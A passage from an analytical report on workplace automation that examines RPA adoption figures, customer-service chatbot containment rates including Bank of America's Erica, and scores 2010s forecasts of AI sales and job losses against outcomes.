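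Other companies measured their gains in hours. Telkomsel, Indonesia's largest telecoms company, started in January 2020 and had automated about 100 processes by the time of Deloitte's 2022 report, which credits them with saving more than 110,000 hours a month in 2021. At 150 working hours a month, that equals the working time of more than 700 people. But an hour saved reduces costs only if the company employs fewer people or gives them other useful work. *Get ready for robots* (2016), a guide from the consulting firm EY, warns that unless a company reorganises, staff "drift off" to other tasks when robots take over part of their job. Some of those tasks may be worth doing, and customers may notice the difference, but the saving does not appear in the accounts.

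### The 30% to 50% failure rate

Sellers of related software have repeated a statistic that originated in the same EY guide, which says "we have seen as many as 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail". The guide gives no sample, period or definition of failure. Its worked example is a small project that takes 10 to 15 weeks instead of two to four, which may lead managers to cancel it. "Failure" could therefore mean anything from a late project to an abandoned one.

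EY also saw a disproportionate number of failures, because companies often called it in after a first attempt had gone wrong. Suppose 1,000 companies try RPA and 100 of them fail. If EY works with 50 of the failures and 100 of the 900 successes, a third of the projects it sees have failed, compared with 10% overall. EY sold this rescue work, so it had a reason to publicise the risk, although it blamed customers' planning rather than the technology.

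The estimate lost its qualifications when it was repeated. PEX Network's *3 critical steps to make your RPA implementation a success*, an advertisement for a guide by the software company Celonis, attributes to EY the claim that half of RPA implementations fail "due to lack of adoption". If the claim comes from EY's 2016 guide, it omits the lower end of the range, extends a figure for first projects to all projects, and adds a cause that is not among the ten common problems EY lists.

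Pega surveyed 509 decision-makers in about 2019. Half said deployment took longer and was harder than they had expected, and the average deployment took 18 months. About 87% had substantial problems with broken robots, and 41% were spending more time and money on upkeep than they had planned. According to Pega, a robot typically lasts two to three years, and a basic software update can break it.

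Pega sells software for redesigning whole processes, and its summary presents RPA as a short-term fix to use until customers can do that. It also sells robots, particularly the kind that helps employees at their desks, which came out best in the survey. Its choice of questions and headlines reflects those interests. Even so, some answers favoured RPA, with about half of the respondents reporting better efficiency and accuracy and 45% reporting lower costs. Broken robots caused trouble for 87%, but only 41% spent more than expected on upkeep, so at least 46% had the trouble without overspending. Many buyers had evidently budgeted for breakages.

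Pega's 18 months is much longer than other estimates. EY thought a simple automation should take two to four weeks, and Deloitte had seen automations of medium complexity take four to 24 weeks. Pega's respondents may have been describing an entire programme, from the first purchase to robots in several departments. The estimates in weeks are more useful to a company planning its first robot, while Pega's is better suited to planning changes to how a back office works.

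None of these figures measures the share of RPA projects that companies abandoned. That would require following up a list of early buyers, as Gill did for expert systems. Deloitte surveyed a new sample each time, so its figures don't show whether a company gave up RPA between surveys.

### From robots to agents

Companies with robots were already trying out artificial intelligence before large language models arrived. In Deloitte's 2017 survey, 28% of those with more than ten robots were also implementing "cognitive automation", which included tools such as language processing, compared with 6% of those without RPA. The robots may have made it easier to adopt these tools, as Deloitte argued, or the same companies may have had more money and more interest in new technology. Progress was slow. By 2019, 11% of organisations were scaling up automation that included AI, and 48% were neither planning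 nor carrying out a strategy for it.

Vendors described faster adoption. Automation Anywhere (2022), UiPath's main American rival, reported that 56% of respondents to its own survey were "actively scaling" automation, more than twice the share of a year earlier. Deloitte's figure for automation at scale that year was 13%. Both figures can be true, because a company that goes from five robots to ten is actively scaling but still well short of 50.

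SS&C Technologies, an American financial-software company, bought Blue Prism in 2022. UiPath launched a platform in 2025 for running AI agents alongside its robots, and Automation Anywhere and Blue Prism have also moved toward combining the two. In the invoice example, the agent would do the part that used to need a clerk's judgement, such as reading a supplier's email and working out why the amount doesn't match the order. A robot could still type the result into the accounting system, but it will stop if an update moves the amount field on that screen, whether a clerk or an agent sent it the invoice.

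## Customer-service chatbots: counting the conversations finished without a person

A customer-service chatbot has to work out what the customer wants from whatever they type before it can do anything useful, whereas an RPA robot starts from a form whose fields its developer already knows. Companies usually report a chatbot's performance as its containment rate, the share of conversations finished without a person. This rate is simple to calculate but easy to misread.

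### How a 2010s chatbot found its answer

Developers listed the requests they expected customers to make, called intents, and wrote example phrasings and a scripted reply for each. A bank might have an intent called "lost card", with "I can't find my card" and "someone stole my wallet" among its examples, and a script that asked which card was missing, blocked it and ordered a new one. When a customer wrote "I think I left my Visa on the train", the software compared the message with the examples, scored each intent and followed the script for the highest-scoring one. If no score reached a set threshold, it asked the customer to rephrase, showed a menu or passed the conversation to a person. Watson used the same kind of threshold to decide whether to answer a quiz clue.

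Many companies used simpler chatbots. *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes chatbots that search for keywords or lead the customer through a menu. Much of the financial industry was still using them in 2023.

Suppose the customer writes, "The machine kept my card but the money has left my account." The developers have written intents for lost cards and recent transactions, but none for a cash machine that charges the customer without paying out. The chatbot may find no match, or it may block the card and end the conversation without mentioning the money. To fix this, the bank needs a new intent, someone to write the procedure, and a link to the system that handles cash-machine errors, because adding example phrasings to the existing intents won't be enough.

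Each added intent also covers fewer messages than the one before. Suppose 100 intents cover 60% of a company's messages, and each of the next most common requests accounts for one message in 1,000. To cover 70%, the developers would need at least 100 more intents.

### What the containment rate counts

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations in a month, and in 4,000 of them the customer never reaches a person. The containment rate is 40%. If 1,500 of those 4,000 customers gave up, or called the company later about the same problem, the chatbot resolved 2,500 requests, or 25% of the total.

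The company, its software vendor and a critic could describe that month very differently. The last row of the table assumes that 3,500 of the conversations were on subjects the developers had covered.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | 4,000 / 10,000 | 40% |
| Share of requests resolved | 2,500 / 10,000 | 25% |
| "Failure rate", counting every transfer to a person | 6,000 / 10,000 | 60% |
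| Failure rate, counting every unresolved request | 7,500 / 10,000 | 75% |
| Resolution on covered subjects | 2,500 / 3,500 | 71% |

A company can raise its containment rate by making the service worse. If it hides the button for reaching an employee and 500 more customers give up, containment rises to 45% while the share resolved stays at 25%.

If 1,000 of the 1,500 dissatisfied customers called later, the chatbot saved staff from handling 3,000 conversations rather than 4,000, and 500 of those 3,000 customers left without help. To measure resolution, a company has to check whether customers got in touch again about the same problem, by any channel, and ask some of those who didn't whether they got what they needed.

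### The Messenger bots and the "70% failure rate"

Facebook opened its Messenger app to companies' bots in April 2016. It promised services including weather updates, receipts, shipping notifications and live automated messages, according to Naked Security's *Facebook or Google* (2017). There were 11,000 bots by July and more than 30,000 by September, according to The Verge Today. David Marcus, who ran Messenger, admitted that the two weeks developers had before the launch were "probably not" enough to build something great. These counts of bots built don't show how many customers used them.

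In February 2017 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Facebook chatbots could handle only about 30% of requests without human agents. This became the "70% failure rate" that other outlets repeated, often crediting a different source. MediaPost's *Facebook Chatbots Hit 70% Failure Rate* credits The Information and notes that Facebook had not responded to its questions. Naked Security credits The Register, a British technology site. Digiday's *Drop it like it’s bot* reports that Facebook said it was "refocusing" its use of AI after the bots had failed 70% of the time. According to Dice's *Bots*, the 30% came from testing, so it may not describe the bots that customers were using.

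The 70% is 100% minus a containment rate of 30%. Every transfer to a person counts as a failure, even if the customer ended up satisfied, and the other 30% of conversations count as successes, even if some of those customers gave up. Counted the same way, Amelia's failure rate at Credit Suisse in 2018 was at least 80%, in a project that the bank entered for an award. A 30% containment rate was therefore unremarkable for the time, and it was a disappointment mainly because Facebook had promised much more.

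Some companies left anyway, including the clothing retailer Everlane, which had been one of the first with a Messenger bot but dropped it in early 2017 and went back to email. In March, The Register's *Confirmed* (2017) reported that Facebook had indeed reduced its emphasis on AI, and that the bots worked better as a result. Messenger was also experimenting with buttons that appeared when friends seemed to be planning something, such as a restaurant booking. With buttons, a bot doesn't have to identify the customer's intent, because the customer can choose only requests that it can handle. Customers who want something else also benefit, because they can see at once that the bot can't help.

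### Facebook M: a person behind every request

Facebook's own assistant, M, took on a much wider range of tasks. It could book restaurants and flights and, for a time, draw pictures, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*. Facebook also wanted it to negotiate lower utility bills. M could handle such varied requests because contractors oversaw every one, according to Social Media Today. It never got past a limited trial, which began in autumn 2015. Social Media Today, citing The Verge, reports that it had about 2,000 users, all in California.

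M's users could finish everything in one chat window, so to them it would have looked like a chatbot with nearly perfect containment. But its reliance on contractors made it very hard to expand. If each of the 2,000 users made one request a week and each request took a contractor ten minutes, the work would take about 333 hours a week, or nine full-time jobs. At the same rate, a million users would have needed more than 4,400 people.

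CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018) reported on 8 January that M would close on 19 January. Facebook said it had launched the project "to learn what people needed and expected of an assistant". This is plausible, since a small trial with people doing the work is a sensible way to learn what users ask for. Facebook kept the automatic suggestions inside Messenger conversations, which needed no contractors.

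### Chatbots at the banks

Banks were slower to announce chatbots than Facebook's partners, but kept them. By June 2023, the ten largest American commercial banks all had one, according to the CFPB. Some bought theirs from specialist companies, while Capital One and Bank of America built their own.

The CFPB also cites an estimate by Insider Intelligence, a market research company, that over 98 million people, or about 37% of the US population, used a bank's chatbot in 2022. The percentage probably excludes children, since 98 million is 37% of about 265 million, roughly the number of American adults. The company expected 110.9 million users by 2026, a rise of only 13% in four years. Anyone who had tried a chatbot once could count as a user.

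Complaints to the CFPB describe chatbots that failed to help customers. One person was asked to pay a debt they did not owe, and the company's online chat kept telling them to log in to an account they did not have. A credit card customer with a payment due that day went round in circles with the virtual assistant and expected a late fee. The CFPB calls such cases "doom loops". If neither conversation reached an employee, both would count as contained, even though the chatbots had solved neither problem.

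Chatbots were particularly weak at handling disputes. A customer who doesn't use the words the software expects may fail to start the bank's dispute procedure. The CFPB warns that a bank may break the law if its chatbot fails to recognise when a customer is exercising a legal right. Chatbots were also harder to use for people with limited English.

These complaints show that the problems exist, but the CFPB did not calculate how common they were, and satisfied customers rarely write to a regulator. It cites a survey in which 78% of people who had used a chatbot needed a person afterwards, but does not describe the sample or the kinds of company involved. The CFPB judges that chatbots may resolve basic enquiries but are less effective as problems become more complex.

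The CFPB also suggests why weak chatbots could spread so widely. Customers learn how good a bank's service is only after they have joined, when switching is inconvenient, and borrowers can't choose the company that collects their mortgage payments. A bank can therefore save money with a poor chatbot and lose few customers. The CFPB writes that chatbots save $8 billion a year, or about $0.70 per conversation, but its source is a 2017 Juniper Research forecast of what they would save by 2022.

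### Erica, the chatbot that lasted

Companies adopted chatbots quickly, and customers got the best results with simple requests. There is little sign that the share of requests resolved rose quickly. Bank of America's Erica is a demanding test of this pattern because the bank has spent heavily on it for years and kept it running.

Bank of America opened Erica to customers in June 2018. In American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*, Hari Gopalkrishnan, the bank's technology chief, says customers had been calling to order chequebooks or ask about transactions because the features were hard to find on a phone screen. Erica was meant to let them ask in plain English. If a customer types that they want to send Jorge $20 for last week's lunch, Erica matches the message to the payment intent, finds Jorge among the customer's contacts, fills in the amount and the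 note, and asks the customer to confirm. It can answer 700 questions, up from 200, according to Fortune (2025).

Erica had two million users within about a month of launch and ten million by December 2019, according to Bank of America (2022). Bank of America's *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025) reports nearly 50 million by August 2025, but that total includes everyone who had used Erica since launch, even people who tried it once in 2018. Erica has fewer than half that many current users.

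The table uses figures from three annual Bank of America announcements, *B of A Clients Had a Record 23.4 Billion Digital Interactions* (2024), *Digital Interactions by BofA Clients Surge to Over 26 Billion* (2025) and *BofA AI and Digital Innovations Fuel 30 Billion Client Interactions* (2026). The last row comes from the bank's October 2026 fact sheet (Bank of America, 2026), with the quarterly number of interactions multiplied by four.

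| Year | Users | Interactions | Interactions per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18.5 million | 673 million | 36 |
| 2024 | About 20 million | 676 million | 34 |
| 2025 | 20.6 million | Nearly 700 million | 34 |
| 2026, annual rate | 24.2 million | Nearly 800 million | 33 |

Interactions with Erica rose by 28% in 2023 and hardly at all in 2024. Growth returned in 2026, when the number of users rose by about 17%, although the fact sheet does not define a user and may count them differently from earlier sources. The average user has not become more active in three years, so nearly all of the growth since 2023 has come from more people using Erica. The 24.2 million users are about 40% of the bank's 60 million digital customers, and the bank's goal is for 80% of its clients to use Erica.

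Of the first two billion interactions, 800 million were customers' enquiries and 1.2 billion were "insights" from Erica, such as a warning that a subscription price was rising, according to Bank of America's *B of A's Erica Surpasses 2 Billion Interactions* (2024). Jorge Camargo, the bank's head of digital platforms, said in *What 3.2 Billion AI Conversations Taught Bank of America*, a Banking Transformed podcast interview, that the split was still about 40 to 60 in 2026. With that split, a typical user asks Erica about 13 questions a year.

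The questions are mostly simple. In 2024 customers asked Erica for an account or routing number 1.7 million times a month, searched for transactions 1.5 million times and asked for help with transfers or bills 900,000 times. Erica could also list a customer's subscriptions, but customers had to contact the company themselves to cancel one.

The bank claims that more than 98% of clients get the answers they need from Erica, without explaining how it counts them. CashPro Chat, a version of Erica for corporate customers, has a containment rate of about 43%. Some of this gap probably exists because a company's treasurer asks harder questions than someone who wants an account number. But the 98% is a share of clients rather than questions, so a client who got nine answers out of ten might count as a success.

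The bank told investors that Erica does the work of 11,000 people, but whether that is right depends on what customers would have done without it. Erica had about two million interactions a day at the time, or 730 million a year. If 40% were questions, that is 292 million questions a year. At 1,800 hours a year each, 11,000 people work 19.8 million hours, or about four minutes per question. That is a plausible length for a phone call, so the figure is right if nearly every question would otherwise have been a call, though many customers would surely have found information such as their account number some other way.

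CashPro Chat is the best evidence on how fast such software improves. In its first year, 2023, it answered 43% of enquiries. By early 2025 the bank had more than doubled the number of questions the chatbot could handle, and later that year 65% of corporate clients were using it, up from just over half in 2024, but its containment rate was still about 43%. The added questions may have been rare ones, or the newer users may have brought harder problems. Erica has also needed considerable upkeep. The bank had made more than 50,000 changes to it by April 2024 and 85,000 by April 2026, nearly 50 a day over those two years, though some only taught it a common misspelling.

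Erica has done better inside the bank, where employees use their own version for IT and personnel questions. The bank attributes a 55% fall in calls to its IT help desk to the software. That is a much better result than Amelia's at Credit Suisse, and one reason may be that Erica can identify an employee's devices and unlock them remotely. The comparison is uncertain because the bank introduced this version during the pandemic, when employees working from home were making unusually many calls to the help desk, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Bank of America (2026) reports that a different tool, EricaAssist, guides 18,000 customer service representatives during calls and shortens the average call by nearly a minute.

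Erica has therefore outlasted most products of its generation and reached the scale stage, but customers use it for a narrow range of requests. CashPro Chat has improved slowly. In 2025 the customer version of Erica still ran on intents. Gopalkrishnan told American Banker that a large language model would be "overkill" for short questions, and that even 98% accuracy would be too low for a bank. Scripted replies avoid invented facts, but they can still answer a different question from the one the customer asked. Camargo was more enthusiastic about language models in 2026 because they could hold longer conversations, but he thought customers were at least five years from letting AI move money on its own.

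## Scoring the forecasts made in the 2010s

While companies were trying out these products, research firms and consultancies published industry-wide forecasts of software sales, customer service and jobs. Most of the due dates have now passed. A few forecasts came close, and many are impossible to score because of their wording.

### The four things to write down

Scoring a forecast starts with writing down its quantity, population, threshold and date, before looking for the outcome and who measured it. Someone who already knows the outcome may be tempted to read a vague forecast in whichever way makes it right or wrong.

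Deloitte's 2017 expectation for RPA is easy to score because it has a measurable threshold and a date. Deloitte expected 72% of the kind of companies it surveys to have started with RPA by September 2019. Its May 2019 survey found 58%, so the forecast missed.

A forecast that lacks any of the four can't be scored as right or wrong. Neither can one that has all four but predicts something nobody counted. Sales forecasts also need a margin, since nobody predicts a market's exact size. The verdicts below use 20% either way, which is generous over four or five years.

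The best-known figure of the decade can't be scored as a forecast of job losses unless a date is added. In 2013 two Oxford academics, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of computerisation, and many people took this as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would go. *Robots Won't Steal All The Jobs*, an article from the research firm Forrester, quotes them as writing that the jobs were "potentially automatable" over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". The population and the threshold are clear, but the estimate counts jobs that machines could do and sets no date by which employers would have handed them over. As a forecast of job losses, it failed in 2023 if the deadline was ten years, and it stays open until 2033 if the deadline is twenty.

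### Forecasts of software sales

In *Worldwide Cognitive Systems and Artificial Intelligence Revenues Forecast to Surge* (2016), the market research company IDC forecast that worldwide revenue from cognitive and AI systems would rise from nearly $8 billion that year to more than $47 billion in 2020. In 2020, IDC's *Worldwide Spending on Artificial Intelligence Is Expected to Double in Four Years* put that year's spending at $50.1 billion, about 7% above the forecast.

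However, IDC made both the forecast and the later estimate, and it may have changed what it counted between them. The 2016 forecast assumed growth of 55% a year, which would have put 2019 at about $30 billion. The 2020 announcement implies about $44 billion for 2019 and growth of only 14% in 2020. Either the market grew much faster than forecast and then slowed sharply in the pandemic, or IDC was including more by then. IDC has used a broad definition since. *Worldwide Spending on Artificial Intelligence Forecast to Reach $632 Billion in 2028* (2024) includes AI-enabled applications and implies about $230 billion for 2024, twice what IDC had forecast in 2020 for that year.

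IDC's total also measures spending rather than use. Software was forecast to make up nearly half of it, and the rest was hardware and services such as consulting. A project that never reached routine use, like MD Anderson's, adds as much to such a total as a successful project that cost the same.

Forrester forecast that the RPA market would grow from $250 million in 2016 to $2.9 billion in 2021, according to ISM's *As RPA Becomes Smarter, Its Use in Supply Management Grows* (2019). Forrester's *Ghost In The Machine* gives the same figure for 2021. Gartner (2022) put RPA software spending in 2021 at $2.39 billion, 18% below the forecast. TechTarget reported a Forrester estimate of $2.9 billion for what appears to be the same year, but that matches the forecast exactly and may just repeat it, so Gartner's figure is safer to use.

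In November 2018, Gartner (2018) estimated that year's RPA software spending at $680 million and forecast $2.4 billion for 2022. Spending in 2022 was $2.6 billion, 8% above the forecast, according to Gartner's *Market Share Analysis* (2024). But seven months after the forecast, Gartner (2019) raised its 2018 figure to $846 million, 24% above the first estimate. Gartner attributed the increase to the market growing more than it had expected, in which case the 8% comparison is fair. If Gartner had instead started counting more products, the forecast should be raised by the same proportion, to about $3.0 billion, and the result is 13% below it. Both differences fall within the margin.

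A less accurate sales forecast came from Forrester's undated *Key RPA Trends In China*, which predicted $4.2 billion of RPA software sales in 2023. Gartner counted $3.2 billion, 24% less, and the market was still below the forecast a year later, at $3.8 billion, according to PEX Network's *Gartner releases Magic Quadrant for robotic process automation (RPA)*.

A market forecast has to be scored against a figure that uses the same definition of the market. HFS Research, a smaller research firm, put the 2018 market at $1.7 billion, twice Gartner's figure, because it included software that assists employees at their desks. HFS Research's *RPA will reach $2.3bn next year and $4.3bn by 2022* (2018) also reports that the firm's previous forecast for 2018 was $250 million too low, so these firms did not always forecast too high. The HFS forecast for 2022 was 65% above Gartner's figure of $2.6 billion,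 but much of that gap comes from the difference in definitions.

### Forecasts of adoption and customer service

Gartner was better at following up its revenue forecasts than its adoption forecasts. In the same November 2018 announcement, it forecast that 85% of large and very large organisations would have deployed some form of RPA by the end of 2022, up from 60% of organisations with revenue above $1 billion in 2018. That forecast is specific enough to score, but there appears to be no public figure for the outcome. Deloitte's surveys can't be used instead, because their respondents may not match the large organisations in Gartner's forecast.

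In February 2018 Gartner (2018) forecast that a quarter of customer service operations would have virtual agents integrated across their channels by 2020, up from less than 2% in 2017. It also reported that more than half of organisations had already invested in them, which is consistent with the 2017 figure if most of those investments were still purchases or pilots. A year later, in a survey of 452 service leaders, Gartner (2019) found that 37% were piloting or using such software. The forecast came true early if pilots count, but the survey doesn't settle whether it did if the software has to work across phone, web and messaging, as the wording suggests.

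TTEC opened its sales booklet with a line about customers dealing with companies without a human, which came from a brochure for a Gartner event in 2011. Digital Leadership Associates' *Do you think we will ever manage our B2B relationships without interacting* reproduces it as a prediction that customers would "manage 85% of their relationships with the enterprise" without a person by 2020. TTEC's version has 85% of "the relationship". The first could mean that a customer never speaks to anyone at 17 out of 20 companies, and the second that 17 out of 20 contacts with each company involve no person. Neither version defines a contact. If checking a balance on a phone counts, many banks would have passed 85% without a chatbot. If only requests for help count, Amelia's 13% to 20% at Credit Suisse in 2018 fell far short. The forecast therefore can't be scored, which may be why it lasted so long.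 An article quoted in the Digital Leadership Associates post called it "almost true" in 2018.

Gartner (2017) forecast that by 2022, 72% of customer interactions would involve emerging technologies "such as" machine learning, chatbots and mobile messaging. The list is so open-ended that a call routed to the right department by software might count, so this forecast can't be scored either. By 2022, Gartner expected much less of chatbots, forecasting that they would become the main customer service channel at roughly a quarter of organisations by 2027 (Gartner, 2022). Gartner (2025) predicted that no Fortune 500 company will have fully eliminated human customer service by 2028. This forecast can be scored, but it will come true if each company keeps even one human customer service employee.

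### Forecasts of jobs and work

*Smart robots will take over a third of jobs by 2025* (Barajas, 2014) reports that Peter Sondergaard, Gartner's head of research, predicted at a Gartner conference in October 2014 that one job in three would be "converted to software, robots and smart machines" by 2025. Gartner then explained that the prediction was more about a changing relationship between people and machines (Channel Daily News, 2014). Four months later, Silicon Republic's *The Interview* (2015) reported that Gartner expected a third of existing knowledge workers' jobs to disappear, which measures something different in a different group of workers. Gartner's press release from the conference does not include the one-in-three prediction. It forecast that "digital businesses" would need half as many business process workers by 2018 (Gartner, 2014), which is hard to check because nobody keeps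 a list of digital businesses.

If "converted" means that the job no longer exists, the forecast missed by a very wide margin, at least in the United States. Employers cited AI for 71,825 announced job cuts from 2023 to 2025, according to a count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported in HRD's *US could lose 10.4 million jobs to AI and automation*. A third of American jobs is about 57 million. The count leaves out jobs that employers quietly left unfilled, as well as earlier kinds of automation, but even 100 times as many cuts would be about 7 million, or 4% of American jobs.

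Forrester presented its 2015 forecast as a sober alternative to the 47%. It predicted that automation would eliminate 16% of jobs by 2025 and create the equivalent of 9%, a net loss of 7%. The headline, *Robots, AI Will Replace 7% Of US Jobs By 2025*, wrongly presents the net loss as the share of jobs replaced. It is also unclear which jobs the percentages cover. Forrester's page equates the 9% with 8.9 million new jobs, which implies a total of about 99 million, far fewer than all American jobs. On that base, 16% is still about 16 million jobs.

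There is no official count of jobs lost to automation, and total employment can't supply one because it also changes for many other reasons. The best evidence is Forrester's later report, *Only 6% Of Jobs In The US Will Be Automated By 2030* (2026), which argues that labour productivity would have to grow much faster before AI could replace people on a large scale. By that test, the forecast that machines would replace 16% of workers by 2025 was probably wrong.

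Forrester's forecast that software and robots would take over a quarter of all job tasks by 2019 is harder to judge, because it counted tasks that customers would do for themselves. A passenger who checks in online does a task that an airline clerk used to do, and nobody adds up such tasks across the economy.

In 2016 Forrester predicted that robots would take 6% of American jobs by 2021, according to The Next Web's *Robots will ‘steal’ six percent of US jobs by 2021, report suggests* (2016). There is no sign that they did, and Forrester's 2026 forecast gives the same 6% for 2030. Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* acknowledges that predictions of job losses have a poor record, but its example is a prediction by the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, not Forrester's own. Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and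 that hospitals should stop training them. Forrester points out that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff has since grown by 55%. This growth shows that the advice about training was wrong, but it doesn't disprove the claim about ability, because a hospital can have software that reads scans well and still hire radiologists.

Gartner had changed direction by 2017, when it forecast that AI would create 2.3 million jobs and eliminate 1.8 million by 2020. It did not specify a country, and nobody was counting either number. HFS Research's *Gartner fails spectacularly with its 180 degree flip* attacked the reversal. HFS competes with Gartner, but it made a fair point that fewer people are employed when retailers cut shop staff and spend only some of the savings on training.

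In 2013, McKinsey estimated that automated knowledge work would have an economic impact of $5.2 trillion to $6.7 trillion a year by 2025, one of 12 such ranges for different technologies. *McKinsey 50 trillion of value to be created by AI and robotics* (Omohundro, 2015) reproduces the range. McKinsey Global Institute, the firm's research arm, expected consumers to receive much of the value from the 12 technologies together. The time consumers save does not appear in any company's accounts, so nobody can add it up. IDC's later figures imply worldwide AI spending of roughly $300 billion in 2025. Even the low end of McKinsey's range would require a return of about $17 on each of those dollars, which is high, but no measurement rules it out.

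### The scores

| Claim | Due | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC: more than $47 billion a year of cognitive and AI revenue | 2020 | $50.1 billion, by IDC's estimate | Met, though the definition may have widened |
| Forrester: RPA market of $2.9 billion | 2021 | $2.4 billion, by Gartner's count | Close (18% short) |
| Gartner: RPA software spending of $2.4 billion | 2022 | $2.6 billion | Met |
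| Gartner: 25% of customer service operations with virtual agents across channels | 2020 | 37% piloting or using them in 2019 | Met only if pilots count |
| Gartner: customers manage 85% of company relationships without a person | 2020 | No agreed unit to count | Unscorable |
| McKinsey: automated knowledge work worth $5.2 trillion to $6.7 trillion a year | 2025 | Nobody has measured it | Unscorable |
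| Gartner: one job in three "converted" to machines | 2025 | 71,825 US job cuts blamed on AI, 2023 to 2025 | Missed if "converted" means eliminated |
| Forrester: 16% of US jobs gone, 9% created | 2025 | No direct count; Forrester now expects 6% gone by 2030 | Probably missed |
| IBM: $10 billion a year from Watson | 2023 | No published figure; company accounts leave no room for it | Almost certainly missed |
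| Deloitte: 72% of companies started with RPA | 2019 | 58% | Missed |

### Sales forecasts against forecasts of work replaced

Seven of the industry-wide forecasts have a usable outcome. Four concern sales (the three in the table and Forrester's $4.2 billion for 2023), and three of these came within 20%. The other three concern jobs, including Forrester's 6% by 2021, and all missed on an ordinary reading of their wording. If the three successes had fallen at random among the seven, the chance that all would be sales forecasts is 4 in 35, or about one in nine. That is suggestive, but the evidence is weaker with a tighter margin. At 10%, Forrester's 2021 sales forecast also fails, and the chance rises to two in seven.

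The seven forecasts aren't independent either, since three of the four sales forecasts concern RPA and four of the seven came from Forrester. The seven are also limited to forecasts whose wording and outcome are both still public, and firms have more reason to publicise a market that grew as predicted. The sales forecasts mostly looked four or five years ahead, while the two biggest misses on jobs looked ten or more. Forrester's 2016 jobs forecast, which also missed, is the fairest comparison with the sales forecasts because it looked five years ahead.

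Sales are also easier to forecast than the replacement of work. Analysts can ask a few vendors for last year's revenue and project it forward, and many of next year's sales are renewals of existing contracts. A customer can buy software for a pilot, but the software replaces someone's work only if it reaches scale and the employer reorganises around it. RPA sales grew roughly as predicted, while only 13% of Deloitte's respondents had more than 50 automations. Accurate market forecasts are therefore weak evidence for a forecast that AI agents will replace a given share of work.

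### Who relied on the forecasts

The announcements advertised reports and data that the firms sold to clients, but some people took the forecasts literally. Many chief executives did not, however. CIO's *Smart Machines Could Cost Tech Industry Millions of IT Jobs* describes a Gartner survey in which 60% of them called the idea that smart machines could absorb millions of middle-class jobs within 15 years a "futurist fantasy". Gartner thought they were underestimating the threat. The 15 years are not up, but so far the chief executives have been closer to right than Gartner.

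The firms offered their forecasts as a basis for decisions. IDC described its research as helping executives and investors to make "fact-based technology decisions". In 2014, Sondergaard told more than 8,500 technology chiefs and managers to start building staff for 2020 at once. A Silicon Republic journalist wrote in the introduction to an interview that people from IT managers to chief executives based much of their decision-making on Gartner's signals. This is evidence of Gartner's reputation rather than of any particular purchase.

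Sellers relied on the forecasts most visibly, as TTEC did with the 85% forecast, but careful readers used them too. To get a single number for the coming decade, the AI researcher Omohundro took McKinsey's ranges for five technologies as the "likely" impact and arrived at $50 trillion. In the 2017 announcement of its forecasts about 72% of customer interactions and 2.3 million new jobs, Gartner also advised technology chiefs to look hard at vendors' claims that were "inflating expectations".

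## Finding the cause: weak technology or slow organisations

Companies spent about as much on RPA software as analysts had forecast, but automation replaced far less work than job forecasts had suggested. One main explanation is that the products of the 2010s were too weak to read a messy medical record or deal with an unusual request. The other is that organisations were slow to connect the software to their data, redesign jobs around it and decide who would answer for its mistakes.

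A forecast for AI agents depends on whether weak technology or slow organisations did more to hold back the earlier systems, because better models remove the first obstacle but help much less with the second. Suppose a company needs 24 months to get from buying a system to using it widely. If 18 months are spent teaching the software, a model that needs no teaching cuts the total to six. If teaching takes only six months and the rest is spent on security reviews, links to old systems and retraining staff, the company still needs 18 months however good the model is.

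Accounts from the people involved aren't enough to settle the question. EY, which sold help with RPA projects, blamed customers' planning rather than the technology. Lynda Chin, who led MD Anderson's Watson project, blamed hard-to-read medical records and a shortage of data. Both may have been right about what they saw, but each had an interest in that explanation, so it helps to look for evidence that an outsider could check.

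### Six causes and their signs

Software that contains only the knowledge people have entered by hand covers new subjects no faster than its trainers can work, and it falls behind whenever the field changes. The clearest case is Watson for Oncology, which covered seven cancers in nearly six years. "You have to put in the literature, you have to put in cases," its lead trainer told STAT (republished in Scientific American). This was a weakness of the software, because a program that could read and apply a new guideline would not have needed doctors to revise its answers.

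A system without access to the customer's data does well on prepared examples and poorly on live work, and the same version improves as soon as an engineer connects it to that data. At MD Anderson, nobody connected the Oncology Expert Advisor to the hospital's new records system. A better model might have coped with the hard-to-read records that Chin complained of, but neither a better model nor a more efficient hospital could have supplied results from far more patients than one hospital treats.

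If a virtual agent fails mainly on requests outside its script, it will be accurate on the subjects it covers, but the share of all requests it resolves will barely rise as developers add subjects. Bank of America more than doubled the number of questions CashPro Chat could handle, but the chatbot's containment rate stayed at about 43%. A model that can work out an answer without a script should do better, provided the company also lets it act on the answer.

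Accurate advice is of little use to people who already know it, so the most knowledgeable users rely on the software least and their decisions stay the same. The doctors at Bumrungrad in Bangkok saw little point in Watson once they had taught it their own treatments. They judged its accuracy by whether it agreed with them, so greater accuracy would not have helped.

The cost of the people needed to support a system shows up in its invoices, and in small customers leaving while large ones stay. The best example is Nordnet, the small Swedish bank that dropped Amelia. Watson had the same problem. According to Scientific American, a report by the financial firm Jefferies found that potential customers were backing away because of consulting costs.

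Responsibility for errors limits a system when a person must still approve its output after tests have shown it to be accurate. The rules are strictest where a mistake would be expensive, even if mistakes are rare. Bank of America kept scripted answers for Erica because it considered 98% accuracy too low. On 292 million questions a year, a 2% error rate would mean almost six million wrong answers. A more accurate model would help there, but some limits do not depend on accuracy. State licensing rules, for example, required some Allstate employees to pass a change of address to someone else, however good Amelia's guidance was.

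### The same software in different hands

SEB and Nordnet both used Amelia to serve customers in the same country. According to Computer Weekly, Nordnet had hoped to extend it to customers in Norway, Denmark and Finland but gave up within about a year, while SEB kept expanding its use. The difference in the two companies' size could matter.

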